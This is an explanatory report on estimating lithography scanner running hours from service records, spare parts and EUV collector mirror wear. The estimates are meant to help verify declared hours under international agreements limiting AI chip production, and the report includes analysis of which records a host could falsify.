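# Service visits, spare parts and EUV source module replacement as evidence of how much a lithography machine has run

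## How can worn parts show how long a chip-printing machine has run?

A scanner is a lithography machine that prints the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer with light. As it runs, its mirrors lose reflectivity, its lasers weaken and its supply of tin runs down, so engineers come with replacements. This leaves traces in orders, shipping papers, service reports and the worn parts themselves. Someone who knows how long a part usually lasts can use these traces to estimate roughly how long the machine has run.

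An estimate of how long a scanner has run could be useful to an agreement that limits the production of AI chips. In one version, the *host* (the state or company that operates the scanner) would report the hours it ran over a stated period (the *declared hours*). A *verifier*, either another state or an international body, would check the report, mainly for an *overrun*, meaning use beyond the declared hours.

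### What a scanner does, and why AI chips need one

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, the factory (a "fab") coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the scanner projects that layer's design onto the film from a plate called a mask. The scanner exposes one small rectangle at a time, shifting the wafer between exposures, until it has covered the whole wafer. Chemical steps then turn the exposed pattern into a physical one, and the wafer goes back for its next layer.

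How fine a pattern the machine can print depends mostly on the wavelength of the light. The usual rule of thumb is

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics handle, and $k_1$ is a factor for everything else in the process, which a single exposure cannot push below 0.25. Take $k_1 = 0.3$. A good deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, with light of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, gets to about 43 nm. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, with light of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, gets to about 12 nm.

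A fab that has only DUV machines can still make finer patterns than 43 nm, by splitting one layer over several masks and exposing the wafer several times. China's most advanced fabs work this way. It costs more scanner time for each finished chip, and every extra exposure is another chance of misalignment. With EUV a single exposure can often do the same job, which is why the leading fabs use it for the finest layers of their chips. (They use DUV for the rest, so an EUV fab is also a DUV fab.)

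AI chip production is very concentrated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, probably running in only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only *maker* of EUV scanners, meaning the firm that builds the machine and usually services it.

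Inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab to put an upper bound on its output, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest. Running time would make that bound tighter:

$$\text{wafers} \le \frac{\text{scanners} \times \text{hours} \times \text{exposures per hour}}{\text{exposures per wafer}}$$

In an example with invented round numbers, ten EUV scanners each expose 150 wafers an hour, and each wafer needs 20 exposures. If each scanner runs 8,000 hours a year, together they can finish at most 600,000 wafers a year. If each runs 4,000 hours, they can finish at most 300,000. A host that declares 4,000 hours but runs 8,000 can therefore double its output without adding a machine, and a verifier who only counts machines will not notice.

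### Which hosts have which machines

Commercial fabs run EUV scanners in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron operate nearly all of them. No commercial fabs in China run EUV scanners because export rules bar their sale there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes mechanisms for a global pause on AI development, cites the Dutch and American restrictions on these sales as a precedent for its own controls.

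DUV scanners are far more widespread than EUV scanners. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell them, and Chinese fabs own many.

Collector mirrors and tin can only help check declarations by Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the few others with EUV machines. The verifier would have to check a Chinese fab's declaration using parts from DUV machines, chiefly their lasers. Scher and colleagues have in mind an agreement led by the United States and China. The Chinese side would care most about the EUV evidence, and the American side about the DUV evidence. Neither side would get much reassurance from a method that worked on only one type of machine.

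The two types also wear differently because they make light differently. A DUV scanner gets its light from a gas laser and focuses it with lenses. Nearly every material, including air, absorbs EUV light, so an EUV scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses and operates in a near-vacuum. Its light comes from a process much more violent than the one in a gas laser.

### How the EUV source makes light

The source is the part of the scanner where a laser turns molten tin into a glowing plasma. The steps below follow *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, an explainer in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips, with a few details from general knowledge.

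1. A replaceable module, the droplet generator, melts tin and ejects it from a nozzle as a stream of tiny droplets, tens of thousands a second.
2. A fairly weak laser pulse (the pre-pulse) strikes each droplet in flight and flattens it into the shape of a pancake.
3. A second and much stronger pulse (the main pulse) strikes the pancake and turns it into plasma. It knocks as many as 13 electrons off each tin atom, and the hot plasma gives off radiation over a broad range, some of it EUV.
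4. The collector, a large curved mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers the light and directs it toward the rest of the scanner.
5. A first set of mirrors, the illuminator, shapes the beam and sends it to the mask. The mask of an EUV machine is itself a mirror. It reflects the pattern into a last set of mirrors, which shrink the image and project it onto the wafer.

In step 3, every burst of plasma scatters some tin, and the collector mirror sits right beside it. A flow of hydrogen and oxygen turns stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away. This protects the mirror well but not perfectly, so it slowly loses reflectivity. According to Bits&Chips, a collector in today's sources typically lasts "well over a year", so a verifier should not expect to count many collector changes on any one machine.

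A newer generation of EUV scanners, called high-NA, uses a wider aperture to print finer patterns. Its source is essentially the same, tilted by about 28 degrees to suit a different arrangement of mirrors. What a verifier learns about wear in the older sources should therefore apply reasonably well to the newer ones, though this is inferred from the design rather than measured.

### From pulses to hours

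Engineers usually give the life of source parts in pulses, with the gigapulse (Gp), one billion pulses, as the unit. If the source fires $f$ pulses a second, then

$$\text{firing hours} = \frac{\text{Gp} \times 10^9}{3600\,f}$$

At 50,000 pulses a second (50 kHz), one gigapulse (Gp) takes 20,000 seconds, or 5.56 hours. At 100,000 pulses a second (100 kHz), it takes 2.78 hours. A source that fired continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would make about 1,577 Gp at the lower rate and 3,154 Gp at the higher one.

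Two things can go wrong in the conversion. One is the pulse rate. Suppose that worn parts point to 900 Gp over some period. That means 5,000 hours of firing at 50 kHz but only 2,500 at 100 kHz, so a verifier who does not know the rate of each machine is off by a factor of two before considering any other error. A host could also exploit the difference, by attributing heavy wear to a faster source that it does not really have. (A source that fires faster generally also delivers more light, which lets the scanner expose more wafers in an hour. If the purpose is to limit chips, a declaration in pulses might serve better than one in hours.)

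The estimate also depends on what counts as an hour of running. The scanner needs light only while it is exposing a wafer. Between exposures it moves the wafer, swaps it for a new one, measures and calibrates, so an hour of running includes much less than an hour of firing. If a source fires for half of its running time, then 1,000 running hours amount to 500 firing hours, or 90 billion pulses (90 Gp) at 50 kHz. If an agreement used "hours" without specifying running or firing hours, even an honest host and an honest verifier would immediately have grounds for dispute.

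### Four kinds of wear

Scanner parts need replacing for different reasons, and most of those reasons have little to do with how much the machine has printed.

Some wear increases with **firing hours**, the time the source spends making light pulses. In an EUV source, the pulses come from plasma that also throws tin onto the collector, so tin builds up there only when the source fires. The parts of the laser that handle its energy also age with use, as does the chamber where a DUV scanner's gas laser makes its light. This kind of wear is the most useful for checking a declaration, because nobody can print a wafer without firing the source.

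Other wear depends on **stream hours**, the time during which tin droplets flow, whether or not the laser fires at them. A stable stream takes effort to start, so operators have reason to keep it flowing through short pauses. Droplets that the laser doesn't hit land in a catcher. Tin consumption rises with stream hours, as does much of the wear on the droplet generator.

An EUV source cannot fire without a stream of tin droplets, so its stream hours are always at least as great as its firing hours. If the verifier has found all the tin and droplet generators used, they are therefore better evidence that a host has not under-declared its firing hours than that it has. Suppose a host declares 2,000 firing hours. If the tin and generators indicate 5,000 stream hours, the host may have cheated, or it may have left the stream on while the machine stood idle. But if they allow for only 2,200 stream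 hours, the source cannot have fired for more than 2,200 hours.

Some parts need replacing because of **ageing by the calendar** rather than use. Seals harden, filters reach the end of their approved life, and maintenance plans call for an annual overhaul. An idle scanner and a busy one need much the same replacements of this kind, so a verifier who counts them can tell that the machine is being maintained, but learns very little about how much it has run.

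The last kind is **random failure**, such as a circuit board dying, a pump seizing or a nozzle clogging in its first week. Such failures may well be more common on a machine that runs more, but there are few of them. If a scanner running as much as declared would average four random failures a year, and they occur independently, it will have six or more in about one year out of five by chance. Six failures are therefore no sign of an overrun. Pooling failures over a hundred machines would give stronger evidence about the fleet as a whole, but it wouldn't show the verifier which scanner ran too long.

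Only firing wear and stream wear relate directly to declared hours. In the simplest case, if a part lasts $L$ gigapulses (Gp) and the machine has worn out $n$ of these parts, the source has made about $n \times L$ gigapulses. For example, a 500 Gp part lasts 2,778 hours when the source fires at 50 kHz. A host that declares 3,000 firing hours for the year should use about one. Using three would imply about 8,333 hours of firing, close to the 8,760 hours in a year.

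Part replacements are an imperfect measure of how long a machine has run, because use is not the only thing that determines when a part is replaced. A collector darkens as the source fires pulses, but an accident can also ruin it in an afternoon. A fab may replace it early because the machine is already down for other work, or late to finish a large order first. A verifier can't tell these cases apart from the replacement date alone, so the condition of the old part matters too.

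### What proposals for AI agreements ask of fabs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the broadest survey of proposals for international agreements on AI, sorts the policies in eight of them. Six track chip production in some form. Three call for inspections of fabs, two for caps on production, and two for export controls on fab equipment. No row in the survey's tables covers spare parts or service records, but the rows are broad (one source alone lists up to a hundred policies), so one of them could include a passing mention.

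The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have an international technical body monitor chip production, and would halt production at any plant where monitoring does not work. An executive council would have to approve transfers of chip-making equipment by consensus, even between members, and could limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. An annex, still to be written, would set out the monitoring methods.

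An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes verification methods in more detail. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims and is not producing anything without authorization. Firms along the supply chain would document each transfer of components, an arrangement known as chain of custody. An inventory audit might well find spare collectors, but the report does not link such audits to running hours.

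*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists both inspections that would hold a fab to a maximum number of chips and the complete shutdown of a fab, which outsiders could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. It rates the shutdown as technically ready now and the inspections as needing significant further effort. That ordering makes sense, because it is much easier to tell whether a fab is running at all than to check its declared hours, which means finding out whether it is running, say, twice as much as its owner admits.

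*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is one of two proposals that come close to using parts as evidence of running time. It would create an international register of critical equipment, including EUV scanners, key optics and laser systems, masks, and pellicles (the thin membranes that keep particles off a mask). Tags and transfer records would follow these items, auditors would visit suppliers, and inventory mismatches could lead to penalties. This would provide most of the records needed to estimate running time. But the register is meant to stop equipment from reaching a secret fab, and the proposal does not cover how fast a declared fab uses up its parts.

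The nearest precedent is in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The appendix considers a host that truthfully reports its chip-making machines but under-reports what they produce. Baker suggests three ways to detect this: instruments on the machines or their power supply, surveillance of everything that leaves the fab, and monitoring of the fab's purchases for undeclared manufacturing materials. Baker also wants inspectors to look for machine components entering a fab, but as a sign of hidden machines rather than of how much declared machines have run. The appendix describes what could work and expressly does not recommend it as policy.

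None of the fab measures in these proposals uses spare parts or service records to show how long a scanner has run. Baker's purchase monitoring could be extended to spare parts, since fabs buy droplet generators just as they buy chemicals. Nobody appears to have extended it this way and worked out how much the parts would show about a scanner's running time.

### Why look at parts when the machine keeps a log?

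A scanner counts its own pulses, so its log would show the verifier precisely how much it has run. But the log is kept in the host's building. Wasil and colleagues list "doctoring logs" among the ways to defeat a data center inspection, and a host could doctor a fab's logs too. It would be better for the verifier to install its own instruments, as Baker proposes, but the host has to allow them, and they cannot measure anything that happened before they were installed.

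Others besides the host handle replacement parts. A supplier builds the collector, the machine's maker sells it, a carrier ships it, customs officers clear it, an engineer installs it, and the old one may go back for refurbishment. Each of them may keep records for reasons unrelated to arms control, such as billing. A host that wants to hide an overrun can rewrite its own log, but it must also make these other records match, or obtain its parts through a route that leaves no records.

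Nuclear inspectors have caught false declarations in this way. Baker recounts that Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that certain material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Wasil and colleagues point to similar work on national statistics, which compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. A count of collectors or droplet generators could provide evidence closer to this second kind, an input that does not fit the reported output rather than a single incriminating document.

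Another advantage is that verifiers could count parts at the loading dock and read the maker's service files without stopping a scanner. In estimating inspection costs, Baker assumes that a verifier can check production without stopping the fab, for instance by monitoring what goes into the machines and what comes out, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. However, this method would depend heavily on the maker, and the only maker of EUV scanners sells them to the hosts under suspicion.

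## What do service visits record, and who holds the records?

Most of the records that could expose an overrun come from ordinary repairs, and the maker does most of the repairs on EUV scanners. Chip manufacturers often prefer to leave this work to the maker because downtime is so expensive. *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, 2023), a case study at ASML, cites an average cost of €72,000 per hour and says a manufacturer can need up to 27 days to recover from 24 hours of downtime.

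### What a service contract pays for

*Closing the Gap* (Stip, Aerts and van Houtum, 2022), a study of ASML's spare-parts network, reports the company's service contracts guarantee that a customer's machines will be available a certain share of the time. If ASML misses the target, it pays the customer a considerable penalty. The customer gains from recording more downtime and ASML from recording less, so a downtime figure that both accept is probably fairly accurate. But it gives a verifier only an upper limit on running time. A scanner that was down for 1,000 of the year's 8,760 hours ran for at most 7,760, and it may have been idle for half of those.

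A fee for each wafer exposed would help a verifier much more. The maker would then need its own count of wafers, and a host that hid exposures from the verifier would also have to hide them from the maker or pay for them. It is unclear whether any EUV contract works this way. The contracts that Stip and colleagues describe are based on availability.

Contracts do reflect use, but loosely. Stip and colleagues explain that customers whose fabs run at low utilization can accept more downtime, so ASML can agree to less strict terms and keep their parts in a more distant warehouse. If a host declares that its scanners run half the time but pays for the strictest terms, a verifier could reasonably ask why, though there may be an innocent reason, such as a few urgent orders. The utilization figure behind a contract is weaker evidence because it usually comes from the customer's own estimate, and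 demand for parts often turns out higher than that estimate implied.

### One repair, from alarm to closed report

Suppose part of the drive laser, which fires at the tin droplets, fails at a fab in Taiwan. The German company TRUMPF builds this laser, but ASML services it along with the rest of the scanner.

When a scanner develops a fault, it raises an alarm, stops exposing wafers and writes the fault to its log, which the host holds. An engineer reads the log on site or remotely and opens a work order in the maker's service system. Remote diagnostics help a verifier because they give the maker a copy of some machine data soon after the event, when the host has had little time to edit it. How much data the maker receives depends on what the host has agreed to share.

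If the engineer cannot find the cause, they call TRUMPF. Martin Sauter, who heads service for these lasers at TRUMPF, says in Schilling's interview *The reliability of our products is crucial* that the company's experts provide phone support within 30 minutes. He also says that TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to carry out over 95 percent of service actions on the laser themselves. ASML should therefore have nearly the whole service history of the laser, while TRUMPF would have records of the difficult cases and the parts it supplied. Similarly, Zeiss, the German company that makes the scanner's optics, probably knows which mirrors it shipped and which came back, but not much about what happened in between.

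The engineer then orders a replacement and registers how urgent it is. The part normally comes from a warehouse near the fab. An ASML manager told the logistics company DHL that customers expect this. Stip and colleagues write that if that warehouse has run out, the order goes to others in the same region, then to more distant warehouses, including two global ones, and as a last resort to an ASML factory. Each warehouse records what it sends out. ASML monitors the whole network from what it calls a control tower, described in *Improving the service control tower with proactive decision making* (Muller, 2018). A verifier would therefore not have to collect records of parts movements from each warehouse separately.

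Some repairs cause no delivery on the day. Sauter said that TRUMPF keeps suitable spare parts and tools on site. When an engineer uses one of these parts, the later delivery only replaces it in the stock.

When a part crosses a border, the shipper declares its contents and value to customs, and the carrier keeps a waybill. Rare parts are more likely than common ones to be shipped at the time of the repair. Stip and colleagues modeled several of ASML's local warehouses, one of which had to bring in about 72 percent of the rarely requested parts by emergency shipment from outside its region, against 8 percent of the frequently requested ones. Customs records should therefore show rare parts one at a time, close to the date of the repair. Common parts, which probably include many of those that wear out with use, would appear as routine restocking.

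Once the part arrives, the engineer fits it and notes the serial numbers of the old and new parts. For a part that wears with use, the service report would normally also include the machine's pulse count. The host keeps its own record of who entered the cleanroom and when.

The scanner cannot go straight back to production. Engineers first expose and measure test wafers to confirm that it still prints accurately, a step called requalification. Both host and maker have reason to keep the results, because they mark the end of the downtime. (The test exposures also use up pulses without making any chips, so an agreement would have to say whether they count toward the declared hours.)

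The last step before the engineer can close the work order is dealing with the old part. If it can be repaired, it goes to a repair center or back to the supplier, where someone who has probably never met the host's staff inspects it and writes another report. ASML has local repair centers in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China (Middleton, 2023, *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra*).

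### Counting parts without counting them twice

A verifier with all these records could still miscount. Engineers sometimes order a part, find that they do not need it and send it back, so neither orders nor deliveries equal use. For parts stored at the fab, the right sum is

$$\text{parts fitted} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{deliveries} - \text{unused returns} - \text{closing inventory}$$

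The opening inventory is the stock the host holds when monitoring begins. If a fab starts with four of a certain part, receives ten, returns two unused and ends with three, it has fitted nine.

Counting newly made parts would be a worse measure of how much machines have run, because many replacements are repaired parts. ASML wants to reuse parts wherever it can, and one of the design rules in *The House of Re-use* (Calon, Platz and Quesada Ortega) is that every spare part must be repairable. Middleton gives a re-use rate of 87 percent in 2022 for parts returned from customers' machines and ASML's own factories. In the case Neefs and colleagues studied, half of the failed parts could be repaired. At that rate, 100 replacements would need only about 50 new parts. A part can also be installed in several machines over the years, restored to as-new condition each time but keeping its serial number,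 so a verifier has to count installations rather than serial numbers.

### Planned and unplanned work

The laser failure was an example of unplanned maintenance. Planned maintenance follows a schedule, which may be based on the calendar or on the number of pulses fired. A pulse-based schedule is more useful to a verifier because the dates of the jobs indicate how fast the machine has been firing pulses.

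The share of service that is preventive differs from one part of the scanner to another. Sauter described service on the drive laser as mostly preventive, but Neefs and colleagues cite research in which lithography machines as a whole received the smallest share of preventive maintenance of any station in a fab. When ASML offered customers an improved version of one component before the old one had failed, only about 14% accepted. Few managers want to stop a working scanner when doing so delays the rest of the factory.

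Engineers try to do several jobs each time they stop a machine. Calon and colleagues recommend grouping components with similar lifetimes or service intervals into one module, so that an engineer can replace them all at once. This means that not every component in a replaced module has worn out.

The number of visits is also a poor measure because the maker bases engineers near the large fabs, and some are more or less resident there. A resident engineer makes no journey and may work on several scanners in a shift, so there may be no separate visit to count. Work orders are better evidence, because each should name a machine, a job and a time. Resident engineers would also notice if a scanner that the host had declared idle was running every day, but they would be much less likely to notice that a busy machine had run 20 percent more than declared.

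### What research reveals about demand for parts

ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology have studied the company's spare parts together for more than 20 years. *Plans for the perfect pit stop*, in the university's magazine Cursor, reports that the work began in 2002, when ASML held several hundred million euros' worth of parts around the world, and that ASML began using a new planning model in 2006. To plan its stock this way, ASML needs to estimate how often each warehouse will need each part, so it presumably has a long history of demand, but it has published very little of it.

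Neefs and colleagues come closest to giving demand per machine. They report normalized rates of 0.16 failures per machine per year for the old version of their component and 0.02 for the redesigned one. Because normalization hides the true rates, the ratio of the two figures is probably more informative than either figure alone.

The difference in failure rates is large enough to mislead a verifier. With 100 machines, the old component would fail about 16 times a year and the new one twice. Suppose failures rise in proportion to use, and the host fits the new component in every machine and then runs the machines twice as much as it declares. A verifier who didn't know about the new component would expect 16 failures and see about four, and might conclude that the machines had run far less than declared. To avoid this mistake, a verifier needs to know which version of each part is in each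 machine, and only the maker can reliably supply that information.

Stip and colleagues sort parts by the number of requests in the past 12 months: fewer than 5, from 5 to 24, and 24 or more. They also tested ASML's planning model at eight warehouses by measuring the share of requests that local stock could meet directly. That share averaged about 96 percent of the expected level when demand was simulated from the forecast, but about 87 percent with actual demand. They conclude that actual demand is a large contributor to the gap between plan and performance. An outsider with less data would probably predict a single fab's needs less accurately than ASML does, though such errors should partly cancel out over a larger fleet.

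Neither study relates demand for parts to running time. Stip and colleagues assume that requests arrive at random, at an average rate for each group of machines, while Neefs and colleagues assume that a part has the same chance of failing on every day of its life. These assumptions are sensible for deciding how many parts to stock, but they don't show how many more parts a machine uses when it runs for twice as many hours, which is what a verifier most needs to know. ASML could probably work this out by matching its parts data to pulse counts.

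### Which records could a host falsify?

Some of these records depend on the host's word, while falsifying others would require help from people with little reason to give it. The table gives a rough assessment of how hard each record would be to falsify, based on who makes the entries.

| Record | Who holds it | What a false entry would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fault log and pulse count | Host; the maker if it has a remote copy | The host alone, unless the maker already has a copy |
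| Reason for the replacement | Maker | The host alone, if the engineer did not see the failure |
| Serial numbers of the old and new parts | Maker | The maker's engineer |
| Start and end of downtime | Host and maker | Both, although one of them usually loses money by it |
| Parts leaving the warehouse | Maker | Warehouse staff, and someone to adjust the stock accounts |
| Export declaration and waybill | Exporting state and carrier | The shipper alone, unless customs opens the box |
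| Import declaration | Importing state | Little, if that state is itself the host |
| Inspection of the old part | Maker or its supplier | Repair staff, or a host that substitutes another part |

Agreement between the records may be weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them copy one another. For example, a host with 20 scanners might declare ten of them idle. An engineer fits a new part in one of those ten but enters the number of a busy machine on the work order. The warehouse, the carrier and the repair center unknowingly repeat the error, so their files agree. Only the engineer has to lie, or be misled by someone at the fab. But the total number of parts for the 20 scanners is still correct. To hide the part altogether, the host would also need a false entry in the warehouse accounts, or a source of parts that the maker does not know about. Parts records are therefore better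 for checking the declared hours of a whole fab than those of one machine.

Customs records also miss parts that are repaired in the country where they are used. If a part leaves a Taiwanese fab, goes to a repair center in Taiwan and returns to a local warehouse, it never passes through customs. ASML aims to have more repairs done near its customers, and Middleton gives a target of 10 percent of parts by 2025. Each additional local repair center would make customs records less complete.

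### The maker as a witness

For EUV scanners, the verifier would be asking ASML for records about its own customers, and ASML would have legitimate reasons to hesitate. Part lifetimes and failure rates are trade secrets, which is presumably why Neefs and colleagues normalized theirs. ASML's customers also compete with one another, and records of how heavily a fab uses its scanners reveal roughly how many wafers it can sell. If TSMC thought that such data might reach Samsung or Intel, it could cut the remote connection and have its own staff do more of the service work, leaving both ASML and the verifier with less complete records.

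Using service records as evidence could also endanger the engineers. They work inside the host's buildings, often as citizens or residents of the host's country, and a government that saw them as inspectors could expel or prosecute them. An agreement could reduce the danger by having the maker's head office report from its central files, so that no engineer has to accuse a host. Some danger would remain, because the host would know that the files are based on the engineers' reports.

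Service contracts normally oblige each side to keep the other's information confidential, so ASML would also need either the customer's consent or a law that overrides the contract before it could disclose service records. It would be simplest for the host to consent in the agreement itself. Alternatively, the Dutch government could make reporting a condition of its export licenses. The host country's laws might still block disclosure. China's Data Security Law, for instance, bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and a Chinese host might argue that a verifier is such a body.

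For each machine, the maker would need to report only the type and version of every part fitted, the date, and the pulse count when there is one. It could leave out fault descriptions, prices and anything about the patterns being printed. The verifier would also need the right to compare a random sample of entries with the original documents, in case the maker overlooked an overrun by a good customer.

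### The accusation of June 2026

ASML's word has already come into question once, over where a machine was rather than how long it had run. On June 19, 2026, Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they suspected one of its EUV scanners had reached China despite the export ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised the matter directly with the company's leaders.

ASML denied a US accusation that one of its advanced machines had reached China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". ASML also said that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, and argued that nobody could move one unnoticed, let alone operate it. Others in the industry agreed,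 and *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some observers ridiculed the suspicion.

TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) gives the fullest account of ASML's evidence. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington listing 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, with none in China. According to the document, ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV fleet, and customers cannot move a machine without ASML's help.

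ASML therefore relied mainly on a list of locations and on its remote connection to the machines. It argued in general terms that a scanner cannot run for long without ASML's engineers but, as far as press accounts show, did not offer the service records themselves. A list with the date of the latest work order and the latest part fitted for each of the 314 machines would have been harder to dismiss, because TRUMPF, carriers and customers could have confirmed samples of it. It is unclear whether the connection data cover the 26 decommissioned machines, which could also be a source of spare parts.

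The officials' case was even weaker. Speaking anonymously, they told Bloomberg that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment to China. TechSpot adds that this included specialized transport equipment. The officials produced no documents, saying the information was sensitive, and did not say they had proof of a machine operating in China. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had such proof.

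Both sides could have been telling the truth about the parts. ASML designs some modules to work in several kinds of machine, and its denial covers only equipment "specially designed" for EUV. A component that fits both EUV and DUV scanners could reach China legally and still look suspicious on a shipping list. A verifier who used parts to check declared hours would face the same ambiguity and need the maker's part numbers to resolve it.

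The dispute had changed little by December 2026. On December 2, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported an interview in which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company knows the location and operating status of every EUV machine. The article, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), repeats the figures of 314, 26 and none. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would further restrict sales of advanced DUV scanners to China and the servicing of those already there.

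Fouquet's remark is relevant to running time as well as location. If "operating status" includes pulse counts, ASML already has a better measure of how long an EUV scanner has run than any tally of spare parts, and a verifier should ask for those counts first. If it means only that ASML can tell whether a machine is connected and working, the parts records would still add information.

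## What does replacing a collector mirror say about the pulses fired?

The collector mirror is probably the replaceable part of an EUV source most closely linked to the number of light pulses fired, because tin builds up on it mainly while the laser fires. A verifier who knows how much reflectivity a mirror loses per gigapulse can estimate the number of pulses by measuring a worn mirror's reflectivity. Counting replacements gives a much rougher estimate, because the host decides when a mirror is worn enough to replace.

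### How tin damages the mirror

A collector is a bowl about 65 cm across that weighs more than 40 kg. Its coating has around 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair reflects a little of the light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections reinforce one another. Panici and Ruzic, in *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources*, a textbook chapter from the University of Illinois, put the reflectivity of a modern EUV mirror at up to 68 percent. A whole collector reflects less, because light hits its outer parts at a slant. Fomenkov, an ASML engineer, lists 41 percent in a 2019 presentation, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*.

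Fast tin ions do the most lasting damage, which nobody can repair inside the machine. When the laser heats the tin, the lighter electrons escape first, and the positive ions left behind repel one another. Some ions reach energies of several thousand electronvolts, enough to knock atoms out of the mirror's coating or become embedded in it.

Tin vapor settles on the mirror as a film. Wherever the film is more than a few nanometers thick, the mirror reflects almost no EUV light, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020).

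*Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) explains that tin also collects on the walls around the plasma, where laser light can melt it. The collector faces upward, so the drops fall on it and stick. Panici and Ruzic consider large particles of this kind the main cause of lost reflectivity, because gas cannot stop them. If they are right, lost reflectivity is a less reliable measure of pulses for the verifier, since drips need not build up steadily with each pulse the way a film from tin vapor should.

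### How hydrogen protects it

The source vessel contains hydrogen at about 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Ions slow down as they collide with the gas, and a steady flow away from the mirror carries off much of the vapor. More hydrogen would stop more tin but would also absorb more EUV light. Designers typically accept a loss of 20 to 30 percent of the light, according to *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017). At such low pressures, the hydrogen protects the mirror only partially (*In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors*, 2018).

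Hydrogen also cleans the mirror. The plasma and its radiation split some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the surface:

$$\mathrm{Sn} + 4\,\mathrm{H} \rightarrow \mathrm{SnH_4}$$

The product, stannane, is a gas that the pumps can remove. But some of it breaks up on the way, either because light splits it or because it touches a surface that already has tin on it, and its tin settles again. If a share $p$ of the stannane ends up this way, then

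$$\text{net cleaning rate} = \text{rate of stannane formation} \times (1 - p)$$

Panici and Ruzic describe an experiment in which this effect may have been large. Van Herpen and colleagues used hydrogen atoms to remove a 10 nm film of tin from an EUV mirror. The removal rate fell from 28 nm a minute to 0.3 nm a minute as the film thinned. The suspected cause was stannane putting tin back.

The tin on a worn mirror is therefore the amount deposited minus the amount removed by cleaning. A small change in either can have a large effect on how much tin is left, which helps explain why wear rates have changed so much.

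### Wear rates since 2016

ASML has published several figures for the average loss of reflectivity per gigapulse. Fomenkov and colleagues show 0.6 percent for 2016 and 0.4 percent for 2017. In a July 2019 talk covered by WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), ASML's Anthony Yen gave a rate of about 0.15 percent and said the company wanted less than 0.1 percent. Fomenkov's presentation that November also gives 0.15 percent.

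In a forum post, *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen summarizes a conference talk by ASML's Matthew Graham, who reported that mirrors lost 10 percent of their reflectivity after 200 Gp, or 0.05 percent per Gp. The talk is based on Brandt, Fomenkov and Graham (2021), *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing*. The paper's abstract mentions 250 W sources, 92 percent availability and work on collector protection, but no wear rate. Chen's number is still plausible, because Panici and Ruzic reproduce ASML data with a loss of 0.04 percent per Gp.

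| Year | Scanner model | Source power | Loss per Gp | Pulses to a 10% loss | Continuous firing at 50 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 17 Gp | 4 days |
| 2017 | NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 25 Gp | 6 days |
| 2019 | NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 67 Gp | 15 days |
| 2021 | Not stated | 250 W | 0.05% | 200 Gp | 46 days |

ASML does not appear to have published a collector mirror wear rate for its newest machines, the NXE:3800E and the high-NA EXE series. Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput*, report that the NXE:3800E has a source of more than 500 W and an "improved collector design", but their abstract does not give a wear rate. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, add that the machine has a higher droplet rate and a new system for managing tin. They specify its throughput for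 a "clean collector", so ASML evidently expects some decline.

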